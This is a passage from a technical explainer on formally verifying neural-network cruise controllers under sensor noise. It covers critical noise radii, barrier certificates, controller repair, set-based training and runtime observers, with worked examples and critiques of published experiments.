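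Jin and colleagues include a perturbation vector with one entry per state variable. It enlarges the box of next states in every step, so it represents a disturbance of the motion, not observation noise. In the platoon test, all seven entries were zero. In another of their tests, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, allowing the position to shift by 0.0001 in every step tripled the number of explored cells, from 1.3 to 3.9 million, and increased the time from 19 to 62 minutes.

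To account for observation noise, the program would have to look up more commands. If the gap reading can be wrong by 1 m and the velocity reading by 0.5 m/s, a car in one cell may receive the command for any of 21 × 11 = 231 cells. The program would then add the next states for all of these commands to the list. The table lookups take little computation per cell, but the boxes of next states would be larger, so the program would have to explore more cells. The method also can't verify an ordinary network, only one trained on cells.

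### Polyhedra with chosen directions

The third method directly tests cruise control with noisy readings. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, compute reachable sets forward in time, as a fixed-time proof does, but stop when a new set lies inside the sets already found. No state outside those sets can then be reached, so their union is an invariant. Kresse and colleagues use a similar stopping rule for cruise control, and all their runs satisfied it within 200 steps.

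Whether the sets ever stop growing depends on their shape. Bacci and colleagues use template polyhedra, which are sets with flat faces whose directions the user picks in advance. Their cruise control model stores the position, velocity and acceleration of each car, and they compared three templates on one network:

- **Boxes** limit each variable separately. They lose the link between the two positions, so the computed sets soon include collisions.
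- **Octagons** also limit sums and differences of pairs of variables. They keep track of the gap and avoid collisions, but they also record how far the cars have travelled. Since the cars keep moving forward, every set is new and the computation never ends.
- **A custom template** limits the gap, the velocity difference, the lead's velocity and the ego vehicle's acceleration. It ignores absolute positions, so later sets can fit inside earlier ones.

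The two-state model does the same by not storing the positions. Using this method on the six-state benchmark requires choosing the directions well, which Bacci and colleagues did by hand.

For each direction, a mixed-integer program finds the farthest point that the cars can reach in one step. The program includes the true state, the reading error, the state of each neuron and the next state as variables, which keeps the reading tied to the true state. When Bacci and colleagues analysed the network separately and then combined the result with the cars' motion, they could not prove safety for any of their networks.

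In the tests, the lead vehicle drives at 28 m/s, and every 0.1 seconds the network chooses between accelerating and braking at 1 m/s². It reads the gap and the ego velocity. Bacci and colleagues trained 22 networks and allowed 300 seconds for each proof:

| Noise radius | Proved safe | Average steps until no new states | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| 0.05 m and 0.05 m/s | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |

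The averages include only the successful proofs, so the lower numbers in the second row don't mean that noise makes the problem easier.

An error of 5 cm is far smaller than one would expect from a car's sensors, yet it reduced the number of proofs by three quarters. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a small fraction of the networks remain safe, but their results show only that a small fraction could still be proved safe. The method returns no counterexamples, so a network without a proof may also be safe. The physics alone doesn't explain the drop. At an approach speed of 8 m/s and a braking limit of 1 m/s², noise raises the distance required by the braking condition from 32 m to 32.45 m. But these networks have only two commands, so near the point where a network switches between them, a tiny error can replace braking with acceleration and change the command by 2 m/s². The analysis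 then has to follow both possibilities, which takes time and makes the sets larger.

The published starting states are also a problem. They put the lead vehicle 30 to 50 m ahead and the ego vehicle at 36 m/s, so the gap closes at 8 m/s. With braking at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 32 m before the speeds match, so a collision is unavoidable from the shortest starting gaps. No network could be safe from all of these states, let alone 20 of 22. Either the paper misprints the starting states or the proofs are wrong. A misprint seems more likely, but it leaves unclear which situations the proofs cover. The experiment shows that the method can find invariants for noisy cruise control, but the counts of 20 and 5 deserve less trust.

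### When the lead vehicle may brake

The cruise control proofs described so far assume that the lead vehicle drives at constant speed. If the lead can brake, the invariant needs at least three variables, the gap and both vehicles' velocities. Prebet and colleagues use a logical proof for this case. Control engineers can instead use numerical methods to compute a controlled invariant set, which is a set of states where, from every state, some available command keeps the next state in the set.

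For a linear model of the cars, a program can compute such a set as a polytope, a shape bounded by flat faces. Checking a given controller then means checking one time step. For every state in the set and every permitted acceleration of the lead vehicle, the controller's command must keep the next state in the set. The condition has to cover every lead acceleration because, if the definition required only some acceleration that keeps the state inside, the proof could rely on the lead speeding up whenever the ego vehicle gets too close.

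If the controller passes, the set is an invariant of the closed loop. If it fails, it can leave the set. Once it leaves the largest possible controlled invariant set, a collision can no longer be ruled out, whatever the ego vehicle does next. However, programs often compute a smaller set to save time, and a controller that leaves the smaller set may still be safe.

The standard version of this check uses exact readings, but it may be the easiest of the methods above to extend to noise. The motion is linear in the command and the faces are flat, so a network verifier can handle the one-step check without Mosaic's treatment of curves. Noise adds one error variable for each measurement, and the condition on the next state stays the same.

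Noise adds more to the required gap when the lead can brake than when it holds a constant speed. In the earlier example, both cars drive at 30 m/s, the lead can brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². With exact readings, the ego vehicle needs a gap of about 22 m. If the gap reading can be wrong by up to 1 m, and the ego velocity and relative velocity readings by up to 0.5 m/s each, then in the worst case the ego vehicle is travelling at 30.5 m/s and the lead at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle covers 3.05 m before it brakes and 77.5 m while braking, and the lead stops after 56.25 m. Adding 1 m for the gap error gives a required reading of 25.3 m. For a lead at constant speed, the noisy condition would require only 1.02 m when the readings show equal speeds.

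## How large a noise radius can a controller tolerate, and what holds beyond it?

A proof of safety at one noise radius also covers every smaller radius, because errors that stay within 0.5 m also stay within 1 m. For the same reason, a sequence of errors that causes a collision at one radius is also a counterexample at every larger radius.

Each combination of controller, starting states and time limit has a critical noise radius, below which every drive is safe and above which some sequence of observation errors causes a violation. Proofs give lower bounds on this radius and counterexamples give upper bounds. If a tool proves safety at 0.3 m and someone finds a collision at 0.8 m, the critical radius lies between those two values.

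### A controller whose critical radius is easy to calculate

This example uses the linear controller a = 0.2(30 − p) − v again. The lead vehicle keeps a constant speed, and the ego vehicle starts 30 m behind it at the same speed. To keep the calculation simple, we assume that the controller reads its sensors continuously and can command any acceleration. The gap reading may be wrong by up to r metres and the relative velocity reading by up to r/2 m/s.

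Suppose the gap reads r metres too long and the relative velocity r/2 m/s too high for the whole drive. The ego vehicle then moves closer until the command and the true relative velocity are both zero:

0.2(30 − p − r) − r/2 = 0, so p = 30 − 3.5r.

The gap error accounts for r metres of this shift and the velocity error for 2.5r metres. The velocity error makes the controller respond as if the lead vehicle were pulling away. Because the controller changes its acceleration by 0.2 m/s² per metre of gap, the gap must be 2.5r metres shorter to cancel that response.

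No other sequence of errors does more damage. With q = p − 30 and the combined error w = 0.2δp + δv, the motion is

q″ + q′ + 0.2q = −w,

where w lies between −0.7r and 0.7r. A brief error at one moment reduces the gap t seconds later in proportion to

h(t) = (e^(−0.276t) − e^(−0.724t)) / 0.447.

This function is never negative, so errors in the same direction always add up, and the worst sequence holds both errors at their limits. The area under h is 5, which again gives a largest shift of 5 × 0.7r = 3.5r. (For a controller that overshoots and oscillates, h would change sign, and the worst errors would switch direction in time with the oscillation.)

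A collision becomes possible once 3.5r exceeds 30. The critical radius is therefore about 8.6, or 8.6 m for the gap and 4.3 m/s for the relative velocity. Limits on acceleration and braking wouldn't raise it, because a constant error would still bring the car towards the same final gap, only more slowly. The critical radius is this large mainly because the target gap is 30 m. With a 10 m target, it would be 2.9.

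The time limit matters as well, because the gap takes a while to shrink:

| Time limit | Critical error in the gap | Critical error in the relative velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 14.0 m | 7.0 m/s |
| 10 s | 9.5 m | 4.8 m/s |
| 20 s | 8.6 m | 4.3 m/s |
| None | 8.6 m | 4.3 m/s |

A 5-second analysis would overstate what this controller can tolerate on a long drive by more than 60%.

If the gap and velocity readings have separate noise radii, ε_p and ε_v, the critical radius becomes a line, ε_p + 5ε_v = 30. The controller tolerates almost 30 m of gap error if the velocity reading is exact, or almost 6 m/s of velocity error if the gap reading is exact. A single published radius is one point on such a boundary, and the scaling of the two errors determines which point.

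The invariant that bounds y₁ and y₂, two combinations of gap and relative velocity, proves safety only up to r ≈ 4 when the set is made just large enough for the noise. Without the exact calculation, this proof and the constant-error counterexample would show only that the critical radius lies between 4 and 8.6. For neural networks, an exact calculation is normally unavailable, and only bounds like these are known.

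### Narrowing the range for a network

The simplest way to narrow the range is a binary search over the radius. A "verified" result raises the lower end, a "falsified" result lowers the upper end, and an "unknown" result moves neither. Unknowns are most likely near the critical radius, where the true reachable set almost touches the unsafe set and even a small over-approximation can make the computed set overlap it.

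A real tool might also prove safety at 0.5 m but return "unknown" at 0.4 m because it happened to split the states less effectively at the smaller radius. The proof at 0.5 m also establishes safety at 0.4 m.

The noisy cruise control experiment by Bacci and colleagues gives only a lower bound on the critical radius. Taken at face value, it shows that the radius is at least 0.05 m and 0.05 m/s for the 5 networks that passed.

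### Searching for the smallest harmful noise

For a network that picks from a short list of commands, minimum-noise search can find the critical radius almost exactly. It builds a tree whose root is the starting state, and each state has one branch for every command the network could give there. Each branch is labeled with the smallest reading error that would make the network give that command. This error is zero for the command the network gives when the reading is exact.

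The search finds these numbers by calling a network verifier repeatedly. Each call checks whether any reading within a given radius of the true state, say 1%, produces the command in question, and the search then halves or raises the radius depending on the result. The verifier also returns any such reading it finds, so the search collects the errors that an attacker would need.

The noise radius needed to follow a path through the tree is the largest error on that path, not the sum of its errors, because the radius limits each error separately. Suppose one path to a collision needs errors of 0.3%, 0.9% and 0%, and another needs 0.6%, 0.6% and 0.5%. The first needs a radius of 0.9% and the second only 0.6%, so the second is more dangerous even though its errors add up to more.

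The search always extends the available branch that requires the least noise, and it stops when it reaches an unsafe state. The path it has found then requires the least noise of any path to an unsafe state. Suppose instead that it returned a path requiring 0.6% noise although another path to a collision required only 0.5%. Every branch of that other path would require 0.5% or less, so the search would have followed it to its end before extending any branch that requires 0.6%. Stopping the search early can also give a useful result. If it has explored all branches that require less than 0.4% noise without finding a collision, no noise below 0.4% can cause one within the permitted number of steps.

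This guarantee is exact only up to the tolerance of the halving procedure, which was 0.01% of each input's range in the published tests. It requires a finite list of commands and a tree that doesn't grow too large, so searches forward in time need a maximum length. It also applies to only one starting state. For a set of starting states, the developers used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses promising states to test next based on earlier results, but this proves nothing about the states it doesn't test. The search can also run backwards from a collision state until it finds a safe start, without a maximum length.

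The developers tested the search on four systems, none of them cruise control. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the smallest noise that led to a collision was 0.63% of the input ranges. The corresponding figure was 1.6% for a cart balancing a pole over 15 steps, and 7.1% for an aircraft joining a formation. For the fourth system, a simulated lunar lander, the search found crashes from starting states that were safe with exact readings.

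The cart-pole test also shows that an upper bound from an ordinary attack can be far too high. Of three published attack methods used on the same controller, the best, which trains a second network to choose the errors, first made it fail at 1.65%, close to the true minimum. The other two first succeeded at 13.2% and 14.7%, which would overestimate the critical radius about eight- or ninefold.

The critical radius depends on which commands a controller can choose from, so a radius for a simplified controller doesn't apply to the one it replaced. In the formation test, the developers replaced a continuous controller with one that chose from a few settings, then replayed the harmful errors against the original. The aircraft came close to each other, but none of the replays ended in a collision.

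Most neural cruise controllers output a continuous command, which rules the method out. It would suit Bacci and colleagues' networks, which choose between only two commands. Such a network makes 50 choices in 5 seconds, and the 2⁵⁰ possible sequences are too many to follow one by one, but many of them lead to the same state. If the lead vehicle holds a constant speed, the two-state model can reach only about 21,000 combinations of gap and relative velocity after 50 steps. A search that merged identical states would have to examine about 250,000 states over the 50 steps, which looks feasible for a network this small.

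### Barrier certificates with noisy readings

Minimum-noise search handles one start and a limited number of steps. A barrier certificate covers a whole set of starts and a drive of any length, at one chosen radius. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, extend the standard definition to noisy readings. They look for a function B of the true state that satisfies three conditions:

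- B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- B(f(x, π(x + δ))) ≤ (1 − λ)B(x) for every state x and every error δ within the noise radius, where λ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1.

The third condition makes the set of states with B(x) ≤ 0 invariant under any observation error within the noise limits. Zhi and colleagues describe the noise as random, but this condition uses only the limits of the noise, so a certificate is a worst-case proof.

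The linear controller has an explicit certificate, B = max(|y₁|/7, |y₂|/14) − 1, where y₁ = q + 1.30v and y₂ = q + 3.65v come from the hand-made invariant. For errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s and a control period of 0.1 seconds, B satisfies the third condition with λ = 0.027.

For a neural controller, a suitable formula is much harder to guess, so Zhi and colleagues train a second network to serve as B. Their tool, UniQQ, fits this network to the conditions at a grid of sample states, then checks whether the conditions hold everywhere. It adds any states where they fail to the training examples and repeats the cycle until the check succeeds or time runs out. Because the proof rests on the check, poor training can lead to an "unknown" result but not a false proof.

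Sometimes UniQQ finds no certificate for a safe system because the third condition is too strict when applied to a single step. It can then try a relaxed version, which requires B to be at most zero in a state only if B was at most zero in the two states before it. The condition then no longer applies to states with B ≤ 0 that can't be reached in one step from another state with B ≤ 0.

Zhi and colleagues tested four standard control problems with neural controllers, again without cruise control. Two of them show how the method brackets a critical radius. For the cart-pole at a radius of 0.01, and for Tora, an oscillating cart with a rotating weight, at 0.02, UniQQ found no ordinary certificate but did find a two-step one. At 0.03 for the cart-pole and 0.04 for Tora it found neither, and some simulated runs entered the unsafe set. The critical radii therefore lie between 0.01 and 0.03 and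 between 0.02 and 0.04. (Each figure applies to all state variables in their own units, so the two systems aren't comparable.)

For the two-state cruise control model, B would need only two inputs, while the cart-pole has four state variables. The harder part is probably making B precise enough near the boundary of the losing set, where it has almost no room to satisfy the third condition for every permitted error.

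### Resilience to changes in the lead's speed

Control engineers have a closely related measure called resilience. Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, define it as the largest disturbance under which a system still meets its specification. For nonlinear systems, they compute it by bisection, using a solver at each candidate size to search for a sequence of disturbances that violates the specification.

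Two of their results hold for noise radii as well. If a system has to meet two requirements together, its resilience is the smaller of the two separate values. For a set of starting states, it is the value of the most vulnerable one. But the disturbance itself enters in a different place:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + d(t).

In the cruise control example, this disturbance of the motion stands for uncertainty about the lead vehicle's speed and the ego vehicle's rolling resistance.

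In this example, the ego vehicle starts 60 m behind the lead at 15 m/s, and after four steps it must be 60.2 to 60.5 m behind, at 14.6 to 14.9 m/s. Saoud and colleagues obtain a resilience of 0.0042 with a linear approximation and 0.0121 with the solver. The second value allows the lead's speed to vary by 0.012 m/s. Both values are small because the target is only 30 cm wide and the ego vehicle coasts, with no controller that reacts to the gap. They don't measure a margin against collisions, since the cars stay about 60 m apart throughout.

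Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, add a controller and choose its constants to maximize resilience. With a linear formula, the ego vehicle tolerates variations of 0.072 m/s in the lead's speed while passing through two small target regions. This result comes from 100 sampled disturbance sequences, not from a proof covering all possible sequences. When they raised the number of samples from 10 to 500, the computed resilience fell from 0.039 to 0.0305 because the larger sample included more harmful sequences. Even with 500 samples, they guarantee only with 99% confidence that at most 4.6% of new sequences break the specification.

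Tolerances are larger in two scenarios about avoiding collisions at an intersection, though neither involves following another car. Ait Si and colleagues compute a tolerance of 1.12 m/s for a car that has to stay at least 4 m from crossing traffic. In a similar scenario with a fire truck, *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) reports a tolerance of 2.09 m/s, and a disturbance of 3 m/s leads to a collision.

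None of these values can be used as a noise radius, as the linear controller shows. If the lead vehicle slows by 0.5 m/s and keeps the new speed, the gap falls by at most 0.38 m and then returns to 30 m. If the lead keeps its speed but the relative velocity reads 0.5 m/s too high, the gap falls by 2.5 m and stays there. The controller can correct for a change that its sensors measure, but it cannot detect a constant error in the measurement.

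### Probabilities beyond the critical radius

Above the critical radius, some sequence of errors causes a collision, but that sequence may be extremely unlikely. If the distribution of the errors is known, one can bound the probability of a collision.

When UniQQ finds no worst-case certificate, it switches to this problem and looks for a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't increase on average from one step to the next while the state is safe. The probability of staying safe for an unlimited time is then at least 1 − B(x(0)). This bound holds for the same reason that a gambler who starts with 5 cents, can't go into debt and plays only fair or losing games has at most a 5% chance of ever holding a dollar.

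For many systems this bound is zero, and often rightly so. If every hour of driving carries at least some fixed chance of a collision, a drive of unlimited length will almost certainly end in one. Zhi and colleagues therefore also give bounds for a limited number of steps T. If B may rise by c on average in each step, the probability of staying safe is at least

1 − B(x(0)) − cT.

With invented values of B(x(0)) = 0.01 and c = 0.00001, and a control period of 0.1 seconds, the bound guarantees a probability of staying safe of at least 96% for 5 minutes but only 63% for an hour. The paper also derives upper bounds on this probability, as well as bounds that change exponentially with time, which were tighter than the linear ones on longer runs.

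In tests, the computed bounds always enclosed the frequencies seen in simulation. Training B to stay close to simulated results improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. But the published curves are averages over 10,000 starting states, so the guarantee for the most dangerous starting state may be much weaker than the average.

In these tests, the error at each step is drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and the guarantee depends on this distribution. A smaller radius is not necessarily safer, so the guarantee has to be calculated separately for each radius. Uniform errors of up to 1 m can in principle cause fewer collisions than uniform errors of up to 0.5 m, for instance if the network behaves badly when readings are exact and larger errors happen to disrupt that behaviour.

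*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives a probability bound for a neural cruise controller, but the randomness comes from how the controller chooses commands, not from observation noise. The network assigns a probability to each command, and the controller then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The cruise control test uses the same two commands and lead vehicle's speed as the experiment by Bacci and colleagues, but the network receives the exact state.

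The bound is calculated by grouping similar states together, computing the range of probabilities the network assigns to each command within a group, and assuming the worst value in that range. The lowest bound on the probability of a collision within seven steps was 3.1%, which took 152 minutes to compute. Coarser groupings gave bounds of up to 62%. Because these are upper limits, a large one suggests that the grouping lost too much information, not that the controller is dangerous.

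Seven steps is a very short time, though. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the earlier experiment by Bacci and colleagues, the analysis would end at 0.7 seconds. The permitted starting states include a gap of 3 m closing at 4 m/s, from which even full braking at 1 m/s² leads to a collision after 0.84 seconds. The analysis would miss that collision, so the 3.1% can't be read as the chance of a collision on a drive.

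### Errors that persist and errors that change

Whether worst-case or probabilistic analysis is more useful depends largely on how long an error lasts. The difference is easy to calculate for the linear controller. Consider an example in which the errors can reach 10 m in the gap and 5 m/s in the relative velocity, which is above the critical radius, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds.

| Behaviour of the errors | Result |
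|---|---|
| Both stay at their most harmful limits | Collision after about 9 seconds |
| One random pair of errors, constant for the whole drive | Collision on 1 drive in 80 |
| A new random pair every 0.1 seconds | Chance of a collision below 10⁻²⁶ at any sampling instant |

Both random cases draw errors from the same uniform distribution. When the errors change every 0.1 seconds, they mostly cancel, and the gap typically varies by only about 1.6 m around its target. A collision would require a shift 19 times as large, 30 m. Errors that stay constant, like those from a miscalibrated sensor, do not cancel. Electronic noise is closer to the changing case.

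Every unsafe run that the minimum-noise searches found needed errors in more than one step. For ACAS Xu and the formation aircraft, most of the runs needed errors in over three quarters of the steps. The smallest harmful noise is usually a long series of modest errors that push in a consistent direction, which independent random errors almost never produce.

A worst-case proof covers all three rows of the table, but it rules out this controller at 10 m and 5 m/s even for a sensor whose errors change too quickly to do harm. The controller would pass under a probability bound for independent errors, but that bound would be badly wrong for a sensor with a constant offset. One could instead combine a worst-case limit for the offset with a distribution for the fast-changing remainder. This is simple for the linear controller because the two effects on the gap add up. Because they don't add up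 for a neural network, UniQQ's probability conditions would have to hold for every permitted offset, with the offset as an extra input to B.

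## What can be done when a controller fails verification?

A failed proof may be a false alarm, in which case the controller needs no change. If some permitted sequence of errors does cause a collision, engineers can repair the controller, train a new one, or add a second system that supervises it on the road.

### Real counterexamples and false alarms

A counterexample for noisy readings consists of a starting state, the lead vehicle's behaviour and one error per measurement in every control period. Simulating it is the direct way to test it. If the cars collide while all the errors stay within the noise radius, the failure is real, unless rounding errors in the simulation caused it.

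Some set representations, such as zonotopes, can be used to find candidate runs for this test. A tool can pick a point where the zonotope overlaps the unsafe set, find the starting state and reading errors that correspond to it, and simulate that run. If the run stays safe, the tool can try other points, split the set or tighten its bounds.

With observation errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s, the coarsest analysis of the linear controller a = 0.2(30 − p) − v found possible collisions after 2.8 seconds. No simulation can reproduce these collisions, so they are a false alarm, and the remedy is to improve the analysis rather than the controller.

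To save time, the verifier built by Kresse and colleagues merges nearby boxes of states into a larger box. The larger box may contain states that no run enters, which can cause a false alarm. When a merged box fails, the verifier repeats the last step without merging. If the failure disappears, the verifier discards it and no longer merges boxes at that step and place.

It is sometimes unclear whether a controller that fails verification is actually unsafe. Kresse and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a car steering around two obstacles. None had a collision, but the verifier found a possible one at the third step. They changed the controller's commands in 39 small regions of the state space, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs almost never entered several of these regions, so the original failures there may have been either rare events or false alarms. Making such a small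 repair may take less work than determining which they were.

If a run that ends in a real collision started in the losing set, no command could have prevented the collision, so the list of permitted starting states has to change.

### Repairing the controller

Blocking the last bad command is often too late to prevent a collision. In the two-state model with a braking limit of 100 m/s², if the gap is 7 m and closing at 40 m/s, the cars collide within 0.3 seconds even under full braking. One control period earlier, the gap was 11 m and full braking would still have prevented the collision, so the command has to change at that step.

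ReachECO, a program by Kresse and colleagues, finds such earlier mistakes and corrects them. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed command in each, so, as with other grid methods, the analysis never has to bound a network's output. Their controllers consist of small lookup tables that can still learn by gradient methods, as ordinary neural networks do. The repair has five steps:

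1. **Run the analysis forward.** ReachECO computes the reachable boxes period by period. It stops when a box's command leads to a collision or to a state already known to be losing.
2. **Try other commands.** For each failing box, it looks for a command that avoids a collision during the period and ends outside the known losing states.
3. **Go back if nothing works.** It moves to the box one period earlier and looks for a command there that leaves a safe command in every box that can follow. Each further step back makes the plan one period longer. If every command from a box leads only to losing states, ReachECO adds the box to the losing set, which shortens later searches.
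4. **Combine the repairs.** Two failures may call for different commands in the same cell. A constraint solver looks for one command per cell that satisfies all the repairs, and it prefers commands close to the original ones. If there is no solution, ReachECO goes further back.
5. **Check again.** A changed command changes which states come next, so the forward analysis resumes from the earliest affected period.

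The process ends with a proof for drives of any length if a new set of boxes lies inside the previous one. If the analysis reaches its step limit first, the proof covers only that many steps. The output is a small table of corrections, and the controller behaves exactly as before outside the repaired cells.

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always finishes and that any certificate it returns is valid. It will find a safe solution if the commands it tries include one that its over-approximation can confirm and the constraint solver doesn't run out of time. If it gets back to the starting states without finding a safe plan, it returns "unknown".

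ReachECO repaired all five cruise controllers it was tested on and certified them for unlimited time. The controllers were trained in the two-state model, with the lead vehicle at constant speed, and before repair they crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. The repair covered states where the gap is at most 100 m and closing. The starting boxes contained about 96% of the states in this range from which a collision is still avoidable. The remaining states lie along the edge of the losing set, where there is the least room for error.

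| Method | Losing set given? | Time | Certified? | States with a changed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | Yes | 8% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | 19 s | Yes | 13% |
| Retraining the lookup-table controller | Yes | 25 s | Yes | 97% |
| Retraining a ReLU network | Yes | 1,760 s | Yes | 48% |
| Adding local patches to a ReLU network | Yes | 88 s | No | 1% |
| Fine-tuning a ReLU network with a safety reward | No | 47 s | No | 41% |

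The patched network has no certificate because the verifier can't handle its structure, so the patches may well be correct. By contrast, every version of the network fine-tuned with a safety reward still caused crashes in simulation from some starting states near the losing set. The ReLU methods started with a different network, which caused crashes in 13% of runs, so the percentages in the last column aren't fully comparable.

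The 19-second result relied on more prior knowledge than the table indicates. ReachECO wasn't given the losing set, but it was given full braking as the only alternative worth trying. When it had to choose among 11 commands, still without the losing set, the plans for gaps of up to 100 m became too long to search. For gaps of up to 30 m, the search took 29 seconds, or 163 seconds if ReachECO didn't record losing states as it found them. A vehicle that can also steer has no single best emergency command, so the longer search times are a better guide to how long its repair would take.

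When the losing set was known, the repair raised the average reward in this test from 2,434 to 3,861, because the heavy penalties for collisions disappeared.

None of this covers observation noise. When readings are exact, each box of true states lies in one cell and receives one command, but with noise ReachECO would have to check the commands of every cell that a reading could fall into. The cells in the cruise control test are about 2.5 m by 5 m/s. With errors of up to 1 m and 0.5 m/s, readings of the same true state can fall into as many as four cells, and more than 80% of true states have at least two possible cells.

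Finding a repair would also become harder, because a new command in one cell would affect true states in neighbouring cells, and the solver would have to choose the commands for many cells together. Checking a fixed controller avoids the game with hidden information, but repairing one does not, because the solver must again choose commands, each of which has to suit every true state that could produce a given reading.

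### Training a controller that is easier to prove safe

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the network on one reading at a time and does not limit how much its command changes when the reading is slightly wrong. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train on sets of readings instead. At each training step, they take all readings within a chosen noise radius of the state, pass this set through the network as a zonotope, and obtain a set that contains every possible command. The simulated system executes the command at the centre of this set. Training then improves the central command in the usual way, with an added penalty that grows with the logarithm of the command set's width.

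When the set of commands is smaller, noise has less influence and a later proof has less room for over-approximation. Wendl and colleagues tested the method on drones, a pendulum and a navigation task. They could verify the resulting agents for noise radii up to nine times larger than with standard training. They also tried three methods that train on individual harmful readings found by an attack algorithm. Agents trained this way resisted the attacks used in training, but their proven worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary agents.

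The faster version of set-based training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training, and the fuller version took four to five times as long. Agents from the faster version were more cautious. A drone controller, for example, climbed more slowly to its target height. At small noise radii, these agents can perform worse than ordinary ones. Set-based training doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe, so each one still has to pass verification afterwards.

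The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition included a direct comparison. A robot has 6 seconds to drive around an obstacle to a goal, controlled by one of two networks of the same size. One had standard training and the other, called robust, learned from sets. Sasaki and colleagues report these times:

| Tool | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
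| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no proof | 32.6 s |

CORA could verify the standard network only by repeatedly splitting the set of starting states. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one. Verifying the robust network was between 6 and about 180 times faster, depending on the tool. The robot's readings were exact in this test, so the times measure how much easier the robust network is to analyse, not how much noise it tolerates.

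In cruise control, a narrower command interval alone is not evidence of a larger critical radius. Halving both coefficients of the linear controller halves its command interval at every noise radius. But the controller's correction for a short gap also becomes half as strong, so a constant error still shifts the gap by the same distance. The weaker controller also overshoots, so errors that change direction at the right moments do slightly more damage. Its critical radius for unlimited time falls from 8.6 to 8.3 m for the gap, with half that number in metres per second for the velocity. Set-based training also rewards good control, so it may well produce a better controller than halving the coefficients does.

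A more direct approach is to put the verifier inside the training loop. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) shift a controller's constants slightly in both directions and compute the reachable set for each version. They measure how far each set stays from the unsafe states and how close it comes to a goal, then move the constants in the direction that improves both. Training stops when the reachable set meets the requirements, so the finished controller comes with a proof that it meets them.

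On a cruise control problem, this took about 60 updates, compared with more than 13,000 for standard reinforcement learning. The neural controller from standard training stayed safe in 99.8% of simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe because the computed reachable sets became too large after about ten steps.

However, the verified cruise controllers are linear formulas with two constants, not neural networks. When Wang and colleagues tried to train a network using reachable sets computed over 75 steps, the over-approximation was so loose that small adjustments to the network might not affect the computed set, so the set gave no direction for improving the network. They instead trained a network for the first 6 steps and a linear formula for the next 50.

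The scenario is also unrealistic for a car. The ego vehicle starts as little as 122 m behind the lead vehicle, approaches it at up to 12 m/s and must never come closer than 120 m. Losing 12 m/s of approach speed within 2 m requires a deceleration of at least 36 m/s², more than three times what tyres allow. The scenario also assumes exact readings and a lead vehicle travelling at constant speed. The reachable sets could account for noise, but this would make them larger, and the neural version already failed because its sets were too large.

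### Bounding the true state during the drive

Supervision on the road starts from what the car can know about its true state. An interval observer calculates an upper and a lower bound for every state variable and updates both after each reading. For a linear car model, the update of the upper bound has this form:

next upper bound = (A − LC) × current upper bound + L × reading + allowances.

The matrix A describes how the state changes without a command, C describes which variables the sensors measure, and L sets how strongly a new reading corrects the bounds. The allowances cover the largest effects of noise, disturbances and the controller's command. The lower bound follows the same rule with the smallest effects.

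L has to meet two conditions. A − LC must have no negative entries, so that an upper bound always leads to another upper bound. Applying A − LC repeatedly must also shrink any state towards zero, so that the interval doesn't keep widening. The true state then stays between the bounds for the whole drive, provided the starting interval contains it and the noise stays within its limits.

Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, simulated such an observer with a neural cruise controller and the six-state car model. If the whole interval lies within the safe states, the car is safe. If part of it lies outside, Lan calls the car's safety undefined, because the interval may be too wide. The observer also predicts the interval one period ahead, so it can trigger emergency braking early, and it reports a sensor fault when a reading falls outside the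 predicted range.

The simulation is a mild test of noise. The errors are at most 0.001 in each variable, or 1 mm for a position, and the ego vehicle also receives the lead's position, velocity and acceleration by radio. The observer detected sudden offsets of 0.05 m and more in the lead's position. It also detected velocity offsets of 0.12 and 0.2 m/s but missed one of 0.09 m/s, which is 90 times the noise limit, so its interval for the lead's velocity must have been much wider than the noise. Since every variable had its own sensor, taking each reading plus or minus 0.001 would have given tighter bounds on the current state.

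An observer is more useful when it combines different measurements. Suppose the gap reading can be wrong by up to 1 m and the velocity reading by up to 0.5 m/s, and the lead vehicle drives at constant speed. Two gap readings taken 10 seconds apart give the average relative velocity to within 0.2 m/s. Combined with the known braking commands, they give the current relative velocity to the same accuracy, so the observer can detect a constant velocity error of 0.5 m/s. For the linear controller, that error does more than twice as much harm as the 1 m gap error. The observer cannot detect a constant gap error, because shifting every gap by the same amount fits the readings equally well.

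Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, tighten the observer by computing the exact range of the network's commands with a mixed-integer program. The car must solve this program while driving, and the worst-case solving time grows quickly with the size of the network. Both versions of the observer calculate the commands for all readings that fit the current interval. A monitor inside the car could avoid most of this work by looking up the command the network has just given.

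### Filtering the commands

Unlike an observer, which only issues warnings, a command filter sits between the network and the brakes and changes commands that might be unsafe. The safety proof is then about the filter, so even a network that failed verification can control the car with the filter in place.

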